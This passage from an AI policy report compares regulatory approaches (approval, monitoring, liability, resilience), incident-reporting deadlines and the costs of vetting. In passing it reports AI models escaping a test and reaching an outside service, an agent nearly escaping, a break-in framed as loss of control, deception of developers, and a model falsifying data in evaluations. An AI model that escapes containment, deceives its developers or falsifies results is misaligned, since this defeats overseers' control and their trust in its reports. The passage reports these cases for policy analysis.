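Other defences don't depend on controlling developers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policy on AI's risks should centre on making society more resilient. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's abilities.

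For the harms in this report, resilience mostly means ordinary procedures. Banks can delay unusual payments and call customers back. Courts can require lawyers to confirm that they have read every case they cite. Schools can teach pupils to check a chatbot's sources, and can plan how to respond if a pupil makes a fake nude image of a classmate. These measures work whichever model a criminal or careless user chooses, including an open-weight model that no regulator can recall.

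The main objection to relying on resilience is that it moves the cost from the companies that sell AI to everyone else. A large bank can afford new controls more easily than a small charity, and an elderly person who lives alone has no finance department to check a suspicious request. Procedures that rely on human judgement also tend to weaken once people start to trust a machine, as the experiments on biased hiring suggestions showed. Resilience is therefore a poor reason to excuse developers from fixing faults they could fix more cheaply.

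The four approaches differ greatly in how well they suit each harm.

| Harm | Approval | Monitoring and withdrawal | Liability | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected capabilities | Useful if testers find the ability | Useful, but not for downloaded copies | Useful when investigators can trace the damage | Faster software repairs limit the damage |
| Misinformation | Can set a limit on errors, but misses new false stories | Regular audits can find new falsehoods | Works for businesses whose chatbots mislead customers | Readers and courts can check sources |
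| Bias | Works best for narrow uses such as hiring | Employers' records can reveal gaps | Weak, because victims rarely know | Weak, because reviewers follow biased suggestions |
| Deepfake fraud | Little help against tools already public | Companies can close accounts, but not on private computers | Criminals are hard to find, though banks can owe refunds | Strongest, through call-backs and payment delays |

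### What incident reporting lacks

All four approaches would work better with good records of what has gone wrong. Sidhu and colleagues list the current deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York uses the same definition of an incident as California but allows only 72 hours.

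These duties leave out most of the harms in this report. California covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face break-in did not. The break-in might qualify under a clause on models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. An invented court case, a biased shortlist or a €95 million fraud would not normally count. Companies also fail to file reports that the law requires. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

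Aviation collects much more information about near misses than the AI industry does. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. After an accident, independent investigators examine the flight recorders and publish what they find. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for near misses in AI. An engineer who notices that an agent almost escaped from a test may have to choose between telling only the employer and becoming a whistleblower. Outside investigators also depend on what the developer lets them see, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

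Drug regulators also have an estimate of how many people use each product, which AI regulators lack. American drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report them directly. Officials can then use health-insurance records to estimate how many people took the drug and how often they fell ill. AI developers could supply a similar figure by reporting the number of conversations or agent tasks along with each kind of incident. Regulators could then tell whether incidents had increased only because the product was used more.

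No one systematically checks whether companies' repairs work, either. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify the responses that news stories reported for 6,893 entries in three incident collections. The responses ranged from product restrictions and lawsuits to denials. But the researchers could not tell from the stories whether a company had done what it promised or whether the same failure had happened again.

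### What vetting costs

People lose the benefits of a useful product while they wait for it to be vetted. The United States tightened its rules on new drugs in 1962, partly in response to thalidomide. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since then, and he argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers replied that many of the drugs that were not introduced would have been of little value, and that the decline had begun before the rules changed. If vetting delayed chatbots, the losses would include the hours that people save at work and the help that patients might get from a well-tested mental health service.

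Delay can also keep a less safe product in use. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data far more often than GPT-6 Astra. A ten-month review of Astra would have left people with the older model until the middle of 2027. But Astra is also much better at breaking into computer networks, so the same delay would have given software makers more time to prepare. Whether a delay makes people safer depends on which effect is larger, and that will differ between models.

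Fixed costs also favour large companies. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with $10 million spends 50%. California reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That makes sense for the risks of the most powerful models, which few small companies can afford to train. But those duties don't apply to a small company that sells a voice-cloning tool without checking whose voice its customers are copying.
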